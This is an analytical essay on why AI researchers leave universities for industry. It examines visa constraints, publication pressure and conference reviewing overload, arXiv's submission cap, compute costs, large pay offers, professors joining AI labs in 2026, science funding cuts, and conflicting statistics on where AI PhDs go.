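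Most of the other immigrants faced the same OPT limit and the same lottery (Canadians and a few others have easier routes). They were more likely to join the leading employers, but not much more likely to choose industry overall. This fits the idea that visas steer people towards companies that can handle sponsorship, rather than pushing them out of academia. Chinese and Indian graduates went into industry much more often, which the shared rules don't explain. They face longer waits for permanent residence than most other nationalities, so an employer who will sponsor them for years is more valuable to them. They also reported stronger interest in company careers before starting the PhD, so preference may account for much of the gap.

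Fry and Glennon also surveyed the graduates and found that the Asian group and US-educated graduates did not differ significantly in applying for academic jobs or receiving offers. They took this as a sign that the Asian group's academic ambition was no lower. But only 9% of immigrants replied, about 80 people across all origins, and a sample that small could miss a considerable difference.

Internships can change students' preferences as well as lead to jobs. One immigrant student had expected to work on whatever product a company was making, but during an internship, mentors explained that they could "do research without having to apply for grants and funding". Another began the PhD certain of pursuing an academic career and changed their mind over two research internships. The same may happen to US-educated students, but only half as many of them did internships. Fry and Glennon stress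 that all their results are correlations, and students who already lean towards industry are presumably more likely to apply for internships.

### Surveys since 2022

Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers the CSET questions again since 2022. Fry and Glennon came closest, and their list included resources such as computing power. But they surveyed people who had graduated between 2014 and 2018 about their first jobs, so the answers describe the same period as the CSET survey. One adviser they interviewed said that students were attracted to companies because they "have big compute clusters". This is only one remark, but it doesn't fit easily with the low ranking of compute in 2019.

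*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in language processing, was mostly about scientific and ethical opinions. Academics made up 73% of respondents. Of the respondents in industry, 62% called their work "publication-oriented", so many researchers could still join a company at that point without giving up publishing.

In late 2024, the technology company G42, working with the news organisation Semafor, surveyed 750 AI professionals in the United States. According to IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025), 70% rated job security as very important to their long-term satisfaction, 68% a competitive salary and 67% work–life balance. The CSET list had no entry for job security, and most AI professionals are not researchers, so these figures don't show that researchers now care more about money than they did in 2019.

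Preferences can also change quickly, so the 2019 answers may no longer hold. In early 2025, after major changes to American science funding, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine for *Before the Exodus?*. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia. The share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier was 22 percentage points higher.

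## 2020 to 2026: publication pressure, supervision and lab culture

The CSET survey did not ask AI graduates about the pressure to publish, which is one of the most common complaints about academic AI. Critics describe a cycle in which more people enter the field and submit more papers, so conferences have to recruit less experienced reviewers, whose decisions are harder to predict. Authors then send their rejected papers to the next conference, and students decide that they need more papers to be sure of a job. Conference records confirm parts of this cycle, but it is much harder to find out whether it drives people out of universities.

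### More papers than reviewers can read

Submissions to the three main AI conferences grew for years and then jumped in 2026. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives its growth since 2020. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* gives the 2025 count for ICML, and an ICML fact sheet (2026) gives the 2026 count. ICLR (2026) published its own total for 2026, and the organisers of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, gave round figures for the years before and after.

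| Submissions for the conference in | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 | 21,575 | | |
| ICML | | 12,107 | 24,661 | |
| ICLR | | about 12,000 | 19,525 | about 60,000 |

STOC's organisers used the figure of 60,000 ICLR papers to justify new rules of their own, and ICLR's final count of valid papers may be lower. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. With the same number of reviews per paper and per reviewer, 60,000 papers would need about 55,000 reviewers.

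Conferences cannot easily find enough reviewers. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, write that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. The load also falls on area chairs, the editors who weigh the reviews. NeurIPS had 13 papers for each area chair in 2025. The blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes being given 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and having to find time on weekends for the unpaid work.

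Many of the new authors cannot help with reviewing. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, announced a "reviewing crisis" in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). It had received about 17,000 papers in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Since October, any paper submitted without a qualified reviewer or chair has had to enter a lottery for spare reviewing capacity.

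Resubmission adds to the load. Suppose authors write N new papers for each round of conferences, reviewers accept a share a, and authors resubmit a share r of the rejected ones. Once the numbers settle, the total S is

S = N + r(1 − a)S, which gives S = N / (1 − r(1 − a))

If conferences accept 26% of papers, about ICML's rate in 2026, and authors resubmit 80% of the rest, conferences receive 2.45 submissions for every new paper. If they accept 20%, they receive 2.78, which means 13% more reviewing. The 80% is invented, but Cortes and Lawrence traced at least a third of one year's rejected papers to other venues, so resubmission is common.

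### Whether decisions have become noisier

The NeurIPS chairs think the conference's size makes reviewing less reliable. In 2025 they had to appoint more first-time area chairs, and they noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private. They also rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

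The older measurements don't support them. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed slightly less in 2021, although submissions had grown about fivefold. But both experiments came before the 2026 jump in submissions and before reviewers could have a language model do their work.

Some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews. ICLR ran two detectors over its 2026 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-written. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment in which ICML randomly placed some reviewers under a ban on language models and others under a rule that allowed limited help. Scores and final decisions were almost the same under both rules. But in a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of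 the others admitted a use that their rule forbade. The two groups therefore behaved more alike than the organisers intended, which would hide part of any real difference in scores and decisions. Only 1,486 of some 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, and those who had broken the rules had a reason not to answer.

Even if reviewing is no noisier than before, a low acceptance rate rewards submitting more papers. If each paper has a 26% chance and the decisions are independent, an author needs eight submissions for a 90% chance of at least one acceptance. Noise adds to this incentive because extra work on a paper has less effect on whether it is accepted. A student who could spend six months raising one paper's chance from 26% to 40% would expect more acceptances from using that time to write a second ordinary paper (0.52 instead of 0.40).

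Students are right that papers help them get jobs, since Miserocchi and colleagues found that one accepted ICLR paper improved a student's chance of joining a large firm. But more papers do not create more jobs, so when everyone publishes more, each student needs more papers to stand out. NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 together accepted about 17,200 papers, while North American computing departments filled 303 assistant professorships in a year.

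### How many papers each researcher writes

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the current model of AI conferences is unsustainable. Their main evidence on workload comes from CSRankings, a website that counts professors' papers at leading conferences. They calculated

papers per person = AI papers in a year ÷ effective AI faculty

Output per professor in AI doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year in 2024, over twice the figure in other areas of computer science. A professor who publishes in n areas is counted here as 1/n of a person in each. If the trend continues, the AI figure will pass six a year by 2030.

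Chen and colleagues call this a per-author rate, but the denominator counts only professors, and students write most of a professor's papers. If a research group grows from four students to eight, the professor's count doubles even though no student is writing more. The fractions can also inflate the figure. A systems researcher who also starts publishing in AI adds only half a person to the denominator, but all of their AI papers go into the numerator. So the 4.5 shows that AI groups publish much more than they used to, but it doesn't measure how much more each student writes.

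Some researchers submit very large numbers of papers. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, limits each author to 25 submissions for 2027, which it would hardly need to do if nobody came near that number.

### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

Most AI researchers also post their papers on arXiv, usually before a conference has decided whether to accept them. arXiv is a free website where papers appear without full peer review, though volunteer moderators check that each submission is genuine research in the right category. Posting early lets a student claim an idea before another group publishes it.

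Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the rule, explains that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. September submissions rose from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. ArXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

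Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the news site 404 Media that a fairly small group of authors was submitting many poor papers (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. In the year before the cap, arXiv had also stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and threatened a one-year ban for careless AI-written work.

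Gault reports that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years, but Avasthi (2026) gives that figure for arXiv's AI category alone. Avasthi must be right. Total arXiv submissions grew by about 19,800, so if all of computer science had grown sixfold, it could have made up at most a fifth of submissions in 2024, and its actual share was much larger.

The cap had no visible effect on total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% from September, compared with an average rise of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total doesn't show whether the worst submitters sent less. Co-authors can also get round the cap by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a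 paper, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

Avasthi's more basic objection is that a researcher working with AI tools can now get from question to result in days, while under the cap the pace of publishing depends on how much time volunteers have. That fairly describes what arXiv has done, but without the cap the volunteers' time would still be limited, and whoever submitted most would use up most of it.

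The limit of two papers a month is generous for most researchers. It allows 24 papers a year, five times the output that Chen and colleagues calculated for an AI professor's whole group. The limit restrains unusually prolific submitters but doesn't change an ordinary student's reasons for writing another paper.

### Separating reviews from conferences

Chen and colleagues similarly argue that conference caps on submissions do nothing about universities' and employers' demand for papers and can hurt junior researchers, who still have to build a record. They instead propose splitting conferences into a single worldwide system that reviews papers all year, regional meetings of 500 to 1,500 people where authors present accepted papers, and online events that connect the meetings.

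Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, had proposed something similar in a blog post in February 2020. Bengio thought that constant deadlines led students to submit hurried, incremental work and left too little time for checking results and thinking about harder problems. Under his proposal, researchers would submit papers when they were ready to a journal with quick reviewing, and conferences would choose their talks from the accepted papers.

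Both proposals target conference deadlines, and there is a good case for that. Missing one may delay a student's paper by months, whereas journals have no deadline, so a student who needs another week loses only that week. But neither proposal reduces the number of papers people want to publish. Language-processing researchers have already separated much of their reviewing from their conferences through ACL Rolling Review. It reviews papers in regular cycles and lets authors take the reviews to a conference afterwards, but this did not protect it from the crisis of 2026.

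### Signs of distress

To measure the strain on researchers, Chen and colleagues collected 405 threads about conferences, posted between 2022 and 2025 on Reddit's machine learning forum. They scored the threads with VADER, a program that rates text using a list of positive and negative words. VADER rated more than 71% of the threads as negative, and 34.6% of those contained words such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress".

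This is weak evidence. The paper's summary applies the figure of about 35% to all the threads, but its analysis applies it only to the negative ones, which makes it about 100 threads, or a quarter of the total. People are more likely to start a thread about an unfair rejection than about a fair one. A word list also handles technical language badly, and may count "loss" as negative, although in machine learning a loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Without the same analysis of another group, such as law students or nurses, nobody can tell whether 71% is unusual. The threads show what people complain about, but not how many researchers feel that way.

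A better source is *Nature*'s 2025 survey of 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries, summarised in *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025). It covers all the sciences and does not report computing separately. Three-quarters of the students were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, up from 62% in 2022 and slightly above the 71% of 2019. Satisfaction was lowest in China among the larger countries, at 60%.

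| Concern | All students | The 568 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Financial pressures | 42% | 39% |
| Pressure to get published | 41% | 24% |
| Lack of available funding | 36% | 39% |
| Mental health | 31% | 32% |
| Too little mentoring from supervisor | 26% | 23% |
| Politics | 21% | 64% |

Students surveyed worldwide worried about publication pressure almost as often as money. In the United States, where researchers have collected most of the data on AI departures, it came well behind money, funding and mental health. The American students were surveyed during a year of major changes to federal science funding, and worries about politics may have led them to mention some other worries less often. Publication pressure may also be worse in AI than in other sciences. Still, the American figures give reason to doubt that it is a general reason why science students give up on universities.

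Asked where they would most like to work in the end, 52% of students put academia first and 24% industry, compared with 48% and 28% in 2022. Since starting the PhD, 37% said they had become more likely to pursue academic research and 34% less likely. Among those who did not put academia first, half said the funding climate made academia less appealing, and 45% mentioned competition for too few jobs. Salary was the other main reason.

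These explanations are hard to reconcile with Roach and Sauermann's panel study, in which students' views of the job market did not predict who would lose interest in becoming a professor. People may cite the job market because it is a respectable explanation for a change of mind that has other causes. The difference may also be due to timing, since the panel ended in 2013 and the funding climate was worse in 2025.

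### Supervision and working hours

Among the American students, 48% spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor. Of these, 72% were satisfied with their PhD, compared with 81% of those who had an hour or more. Only 49% of the first group said the PhD had matched their expectations, compared with 65% of the second. It is unclear whether less time with a supervisor lowered satisfaction, since students whose projects are going badly may start avoiding their supervisors. Students close to finishing may also need fewer meetings.

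Larger groups are one likely reason for short meetings. A professor who has six hours a week for individual meetings can give six students an hour each, but twelve students only half an hour. The growth in papers per AI professor suggests that groups have grown, though the extra papers could also have come from collaborations with other groups.

Students who have little contact with their supervisor can still have a good relationship with them. In the American sample, 76% were satisfied with their overall relationship with their supervisor and 85% with their independence. Only 48% were satisfied with their pay, and 43% were dissatisfied. Supervisors were weakest at advising on other careers. Three-quarters of students said their supervisor was open to their leaving academia, but only 38% said the supervisor had useful advice about it.

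Most students in China (68%) and the United States (58%), and half of those in Germany, agreed that their university had a culture of long hours, sometimes including nights and weekends. Only 43% of American students thought their university supported a good work–life balance, compared with 59% in Britain.

Competition between AI research groups probably adds to working hours. Chen and colleagues note that about seven months pass between submitting a paper to a conference and presenting it, long enough for newer models to make the results out of date. A rejected paper may no longer be new enough to submit again. Students therefore have reason to worry that another group will publish first, and taking a week off before a deadline is risky.

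An incident at ICLR 2026 showed how much a single decision mattered to some people. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and published the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. The organisers immediately began to receive reports of collusion, threats and harassment aimed at making reviewers change their scores. They froze the discussion, restored the earlier scores and assigned new area chairs. They also rejected the papers of the community members responsible, although many of those involved came from outside the field. The episode does not show how common such behaviour is when reviewers are anonymous.

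### Harassment and the retention of women

In *Nature*'s survey, 51% of American students reported discrimination or harassment during the PhD. The most common forms were sexism or gender discrimination (22%) and bullying or general harassment (17%), followed by racial discrimination (10%). Five per cent reported sexual harassment. Because men also answered the survey, the rate of sexism among women was probably well above 22%. Across all countries, 50% of students who identified as an ethnic minority reported discrimination, compared with 38% of other students. In 2022, 35% of minority students reported it.

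A change of 15 points in three years is large, and some of it may come from differences in who answered or in how readily people use the word. The survey also leaves out students who had already quit, so it cannot show how often harassment ends a career. Those students may have had the worst experiences.

In *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty*, Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues (2023) used employment records to follow about 245,000 tenured and tenure-track professors in American PhD-granting departments. They found that women left academia at higher rates than men at every career age. They also surveyed professors from the same population about their reasons. Women were more likely than men to feel pushed out of a job and less likely to feel drawn to a better one, and they mentioned workplace climate more often than work–life balance.

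This is good evidence that culture matters to retention, but it applies poorly to AI. Much of the difference between men and women came from fields outside science and technology, from less prestigious universities and from professors who already had tenure, whereas most people who leave academic AI are students and other junior researchers. The rise in women's share of academic AI researchers also doesn't rule out a hostile climate, since universities could have recruited more women while losing too many of them.

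### From complaints to departures

To show that pressure or lab culture drives AI researchers out of universities, a study would have to measure conditions in each group before anyone left, and then record who did. The large datasets on AI careers record who left, but not the conditions beforehand. Akcigit and colleagues' payroll records show when a researcher left a university, but not how many hours they worked or how their supervisor treated them. *Nature*'s survey records students' experiences and intentions, but not what they did next. Roach and Sauermann followed the same students over time, but they measured interest in academia, not whether the students left.

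In the ICLR comparison by Miserocchi and colleagues, accepted authors were more likely than rejected ones to join the large firms. This is indirect evidence that frustration with publishing was not the main reason for joining them. It looks more like companies attracting successful students than universities driving out discouraged ones. However, the comparison concentrates on six firms, and a student who gave up research after three rejections would more likely have become a software engineer somewhere else.

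Comparing departures from different groups in the same department would help, but would not fully explain why students leave. If 80% of one professor's students joined companies and 30% of another's did, the first professor might be a bully or might have good contacts at Google. To tell which, we would need to know what the students thought of the professor before they had an offer, because someone who has already decided to leave may remember the group as worse than it was.

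Pressure could also matter even if those who leave and those who stay feel it equally. If nearly every student in a department is overworked, all of them may be readier to accept an offer, but comparing leavers with stayers within that department would not show this effect. Finding it would require comparing departments or countries with different working conditions but similar access to company jobs.

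### Deadlines and long hours in companies

Companies also work their researchers hard. In early 2025 *The New York Times* reported a memo in which Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was about the most productive amount. Company researchers also face deadlines for product launches, and some companies have counted conference papers in performance reviews.

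Academics who move to industry write far fewer papers, so the move relieves the pressure to publish, or at least reduces the opportunity. Payroll records that list only earnings don't show whether they also work fewer hours.

The pay for those hours is easier to compare. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks a year earns about $12 an hour on UW–Madison's minimum stipend for a research assistant, and about $39 an hour on the average starting salary for a new engineering PhD. So a student who leaves because the hours are not worth it may be objecting to the pay as much as the culture, and could consistently accept the same hours at a company.

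## 2022 to 2026: compute, very large pay offers, funding cuts and conflicting counts of departures

In 2019, AI graduates ranked access to compute near the bottom of what they looked for in an employer. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, compute has become a standard explanation for why professors join companies. Companies have also made a few pay offers far larger than any researchers had seen before, and in 2025 the US government began cutting science funding. News reports from 2026 describe professors leaving in growing numbers. The main surveys end earlier and show few professors leaving for companies. They also show that the share of new AI PhDs joining companies fell between 2022 and 2024.

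### What it costs to train a large model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. The total is roughly

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

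A university group would need about 10²⁴ calculations to train a model with 32 billion parameters on five trillion tokens. A single top-end chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take 76 years. A server with eight of these chips would take nine and a half years, and a cluster of a thousand four weeks. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting the cluster would cost about $1.3 million, enough to pay 36 research assistants for a year at UW–Madison's minimum stipend.

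Universities sometimes manage this. A Stanford PhD student developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model of the same size, according to Zhang's (张) *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. But researchers can answer few scientific questions with a single training run. To find out whether a change in the training data makes a model more truthful, a researcher has to train at least two models, one with the change and one without, and usually several more to rule out luck.

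Studying a finished model costs less than training one, but it still takes equipment. Storing a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more. The strongest models are also closed, so a professor can pay to send them questions, but only the company's staff can examine the parameters, the training data or the copies saved during training. Some research questions therefore require access that comes with a company job and that no grant could buy.

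Researchers who never train a model now have computing bills too, because they use AI tools in their work. Stanford has an agreement with Anthropic that gives staff and students access to Claude models. In September 2026 Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, thought the agreement was not enough for AI research and said that computing costs were rising, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

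Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, and are expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security. At the 2026 rate, the four companies would spend the cost of the university's training run in about a minute. Much of the money goes on data centres that serve customers, so their researchers can use only part of it.

### Who builds the large models

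Academic labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026). Their share fell below 10% in the 2020s, and by 2022 companies working alone were building about 81%.

The academic share can fall this far without universities building fewer models. If universities build ten large models a year throughout, while companies go from five to ninety, the academic share drops from 67% to 10%. The figures also count only models, and most research doesn't involve building a large one. In 2019 companies wrote only 32% of AI papers, even though they already employed most AI researchers.

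The compute gap matters a great deal to academics who study how the largest models train, but hardly at all to those who prove theorems about learning, design tests for existing models or apply small models to medical images. If compute drove departures, we would expect academics who study large models to leave much more often than the others, but none of the studies of career moves has sorted people by how much compute their research needs.

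### The largest pay offers

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That is $62.5 million a year, more than 20 times the inflation-adjusted pay needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers in industry in 2021. The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. Meta was therefore competing with investors and other companies, not trying to hire a professor away from a university.

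Large companies have also spent billions of dollars on what Sanders and Schneier call reverse-acquihires, hiring a start-up's best people without buying the start-up. These deals make founding a company more valuable, so they also make leaving a university for a start-up more attractive.

Sanders and Schneier suggest that such payouts may lead technical experts on ordinary salaries to reconsider their careers. The expected value of such an offer would be a poor reason to leave. For a PhD student with a one in 10,000 chance of a $250 million package, that value would be $25,000, or $6,250 a year over the four years. The gap between a postdoc's pay and a new engineering PhD's starting salary is about $51,000 a year, about eight times as much. The big offers could still influence students who overestimate their chances or see the offers as a sign of where the important work is happening.

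The evidence on ordinary raises is much better. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved to industry before 2019 earned 63% more after three years than those who changed universities. No comparable estimate exists for the years since ChatGPT, so it isn't known whether pay for the typical researcher who leaves has risen in step with pay at the top. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes fears that the offers were draining universities, but those fears and a few reported packages don't show how median pay changed.

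### Professors who joined AI companies in 2026

In July 2026 The Information reported that professors were leaving for the leading labs noticeably faster than before. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a steep rise in faculty departures that year. According to Zhang's summary, he thought the consequences were far more serious than most people realise.

Companies were also hiring outside computer science. Tiku (2026) reported in The Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May. In the same month as that article, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. The table also lists a philosopher (Leiter Reports, 2026, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to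 Anthropic (!)*), a centre director (Social Science Space, 2026) and Jelani Nelson of Berkeley, whose move appears in a self-published report, *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* (Koutian Wu, 2026).

| Who | University and subject | New employer | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Southern California, AI | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford, computer science | Meta | Unclear whether on full leave or still teaching |
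| Bo Li | Illinois, computer science | Meta | Not reported |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley, computer science | Anthropic | On leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto, mathematics | OpenAI | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago, economics | Google | On leave |
| Chad Jones | Stanford, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Tino Cuéllar | Stanford, head of a social science centre | Anthropic | On leave |
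| Ben Levinstein | Illinois, philosophy | Anthropic | On leave, then resigned |

Seven of the ten were on leave, and an eighth had started that way. Fortune reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta allowed dual appointments before ChatGPT, so established academics could keep training graduate students. Full leave is a little different, because a professor may do no teaching at all.

Some of the moves were to jobs outside research. Cuéllar took charge of Anthropic's policy work and government relations. The departure disrupted the centre more than most, because Cuéllar had only just become its director and the board had to start looking for a replacement.

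Lists of famous recruits often include people who came from another company rather than a university. Koutian Wu's list also includes John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who went from Google to OpenAI. A rough count by The Atlantic, cited by ifanr, is more useful. It found at least 80 current or former professors, from all subjects, at four leading AI companies. The count includes everyone still at the companies, however long ago they arrived, so it is not an annual rate.

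### The reasons professors gave

Few of the ten have publicly explained their decision in detail. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had joined Google DeepMind earlier, was more explicit. According to ifanr, Dragan wanted the data, compute and budget needed for safety research on the most capable models. Most other explanations come from colleagues, deans and journalists. Soule named computing power, data and the prospect of company share sales. Tiku's longer list includes better pay, possible stock options and a chance to work on what the companies present as the world's most urgent problem.

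Gonzalez expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He thought anyone who had used a company's research resources would find it very hard to give them up and return to supervising graduate students with little equipment. Leave may draw away professors who would never have resigned outright, because they can try the better equipment at no risk and then find that they don't want to lose it.

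Compute explains the departures of the economists and the philosopher less well. Levinstein works on epistemology and decision theory, which need no graphics chips. An economist who studies AI's effect on jobs may want a company's records of how millions of people use its models, which are just as hard to get from outside. So access to things a university can't buy explains more of these departures than compute alone. Tsimerman's job was in safety, so the subject may have mattered more than the equipment.

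These explanations are also hard to check, because the same companies still offer the most compute and the most pay, and needing compute sounds like a better reason to leave than wanting money. A useful comparison would be a public laboratory with a huge cluster and ordinary academic salaries. If professors left universities for such a laboratory at close to the rate they leave for Anthropic, compute would be the better explanation.

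A New York University professor who received many company offers and turned them down told Fortune that teaching commitments came first because responsible AI depends on educating the people who build it. Soule argued that universities still offer the freedom to pursue long-term research without pressure for commercial results. Stern's biologists had accepted lower pay for essentially the same freedom.

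That freedom can shrink quickly after a move. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa who now chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, told Tiku he had received policy papers from former academics whose new employers would not let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so nobody can check how common this is. The economists may fare differently, since part of their job is to produce research for governments. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke, wrote that publishing quickly helps policymakers act "while the window for making decisions is still open".

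### Cuts in science funding

The US government funds much of the research that universities do, and in 2025 the new administration began to cut that funding. The National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computing research, cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, many of them for science education. The administration also tried to limit the number of foreign students. Courts blocked some of these measures, at least at first, but researchers could not know which would last.

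The best measurement of how young scientists reacted to the funding news is a survey by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, which covered biomedicine, not AI. They were already studying how 2,466 laboratories were managed when postdocs began mentioning the news in interviews. In March 2025 they sent six questions to more than 13,000 people and received 916 answers. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* gives the results.

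| | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with or neutral about having done a PhD | 92% | 76% |

Respondents may remember their past plans as more optimistic than they were, which would exaggerate the fall. About a quarter of them had answered the question about PhD satisfaction before the end of 2024, and their old answers agreed with what they now recalled. That is a good check, but it doesn't cover the other two questions, including the one on academic careers, which is the most relevant here.

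A bigger weakness is that only about 7% of those contacted replied, and worried people are more likely to answer a survey about their worries. At the extreme, if nobody who ignored the email had changed their mind, the net loss would be about 200 people out of 13,000, or 1.6%. The true figure is probably well above that, but the answers aren't enough to tell how far. Sadun also pointed out that people don't always act on such intentions.

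Even so, the change in plans found by the survey almost certainly came from conditions in universities, because biomedical companies did not become far more generous between September 2024 and March 2025. The cause is harder to identify in AI, where the funding cuts coincided with the largest pay offers ever made to researchers and a widening compute gap. A computing PhD who chose a company in 2025 could have been responding to any of these.

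In computing, the funding cuts may matter more by reducing the number of PhD places than by causing people to leave. Most research assistantships depend on outside grants, so a professor who expects to lose a grant has reason to admit fewer students. In the departments that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year, PhD applications rose by 78%, from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. Yet the number of new computer science PhD students fell by 15% in 2025, although students evidently still wanted to come. The association doesn't separate the effects of funding, visas and departments' own caution. Visa policy could account for a good deal of the fall, since more than half of those who earned PhDs in the broader AI-related software fields in 2024 were not US residents.

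### Where new AI PhDs went

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that its figures challenge the idea of a brain drain. It reports that 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. But a chart in the same report gives 62.75% for 2024, and an earlier edition, cited by ifanr, gave 70.7% for 2022.

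The percentages differ because they are shares of different totals. The 77% and the 65% are shares of the graduates who went to companies, universities or government. The other two are shares of a total that also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. The table shows both pairs recalculated from the published counts, with the "other" row worked out from the percentages.

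| New AI PhDs, United States and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 280 | 288 |
| Universities | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| **Total in the three sectors** | **362** | **442** |
| Self-employed, unemployed or other | 34 | 17 |
| **Total** | **396** | **459** |
| Companies' share of the three sectors | 77% | 65% |
| Companies' share of the total | 70.7% | 62.75% |
| Universities' share of the total | 20% | 31.6% |

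Measured consistently, the fall from the 2022 peak to 2024 was 12 or 8 points, depending on the measure. Comparing 77% for 2022 with 62.75% for 2024 gives about 14 points because the two figures are measured differently.

Companies hired about as many graduates in 2024 as in 2022, even though their share fell, because hiring by universities nearly doubled. For every 100 graduates who went into the three sectors in 2022, 122 did in 2024. Companies took 77 of the 100 and about 80 (65%) of the 122, while universities took 22 and then 40. The AI Index mistakenly states that the share going to industry stayed flat, when it was the number that did. It also attributes all of the growth to academia, but in the actual counts universities account for 66 of the 80 extra graduates, and companies and government account for the rest.

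These figures are weak evidence that AI graduates had become keener on academic careers. The academic total includes postdocs, so a graduate who takes a postdoc for a year while companies are hiring slowly counts the same as a new professor. The share of new PhDs going to companies also fell by about as much across all of computing, from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, a drop of 8.3 points compared with 8 points in AI on the same basis. Technology companies had laid off large numbers of staff in 2022 and 2023, which probably made them slower to recruit from every specialty.

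The dip then ended. In 2025 companies took 61.4% of new computing PhDs, and the universities' share fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. The number of computer science doctorates rose by 16.1% in the same year, so if departments lost track of about the same proportion of graduates as before, the number going to companies grew by

1.161 × (61.4 ÷ 54.8) − 1 = 30%

In 2025 all the growth in new computing PhDs went to companies, and the number going to universities fell by about 4%. Between 2022 and 2024, nearly all the growth in new AI PhDs had gone to universities. The 2025 figures don't separate out AI, but the share of new AI PhDs going to companies was 8 percentage points above the computing average in both 2022 and 2024. If that gap held, about 69% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2025, close to the 2022 level. The AI Index's case against a brain drain therefore rests on two unusual years.

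### How many professors left computing departments

A count of professors also seems to contradict the news reports. Of the 267 faculty losses that departments reported for 2025, only 20 (7.5%) were moves to non-academic jobs. Another 105 people retired, 101 took a job at another university, 11 went part-time and 5 died. The remaining 25 left for other or unknown reasons. The Computing Research Association concludes that industry accounts for a modest share of the losses.

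This is a small share of professors. The 89 departments that reported every year had about 3,300 tenure-track professors, or 37 each. At that average, the 109 departments that reported their losses had about 4,000, so one professor in 200 left for a non-academic job. In 2021, AI researchers aged 40 and over were leaving academia at a rate of about one in 90 a year.

The number of tenure-track professors in the 89 departments fell at every rank in 2025, for the first time in the years the association compared. Assistant professors fell by 6.6%, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%, or about 160 people in all. Even if all 20 moves to companies had come from these departments, they would account for only an eighth of the decline.

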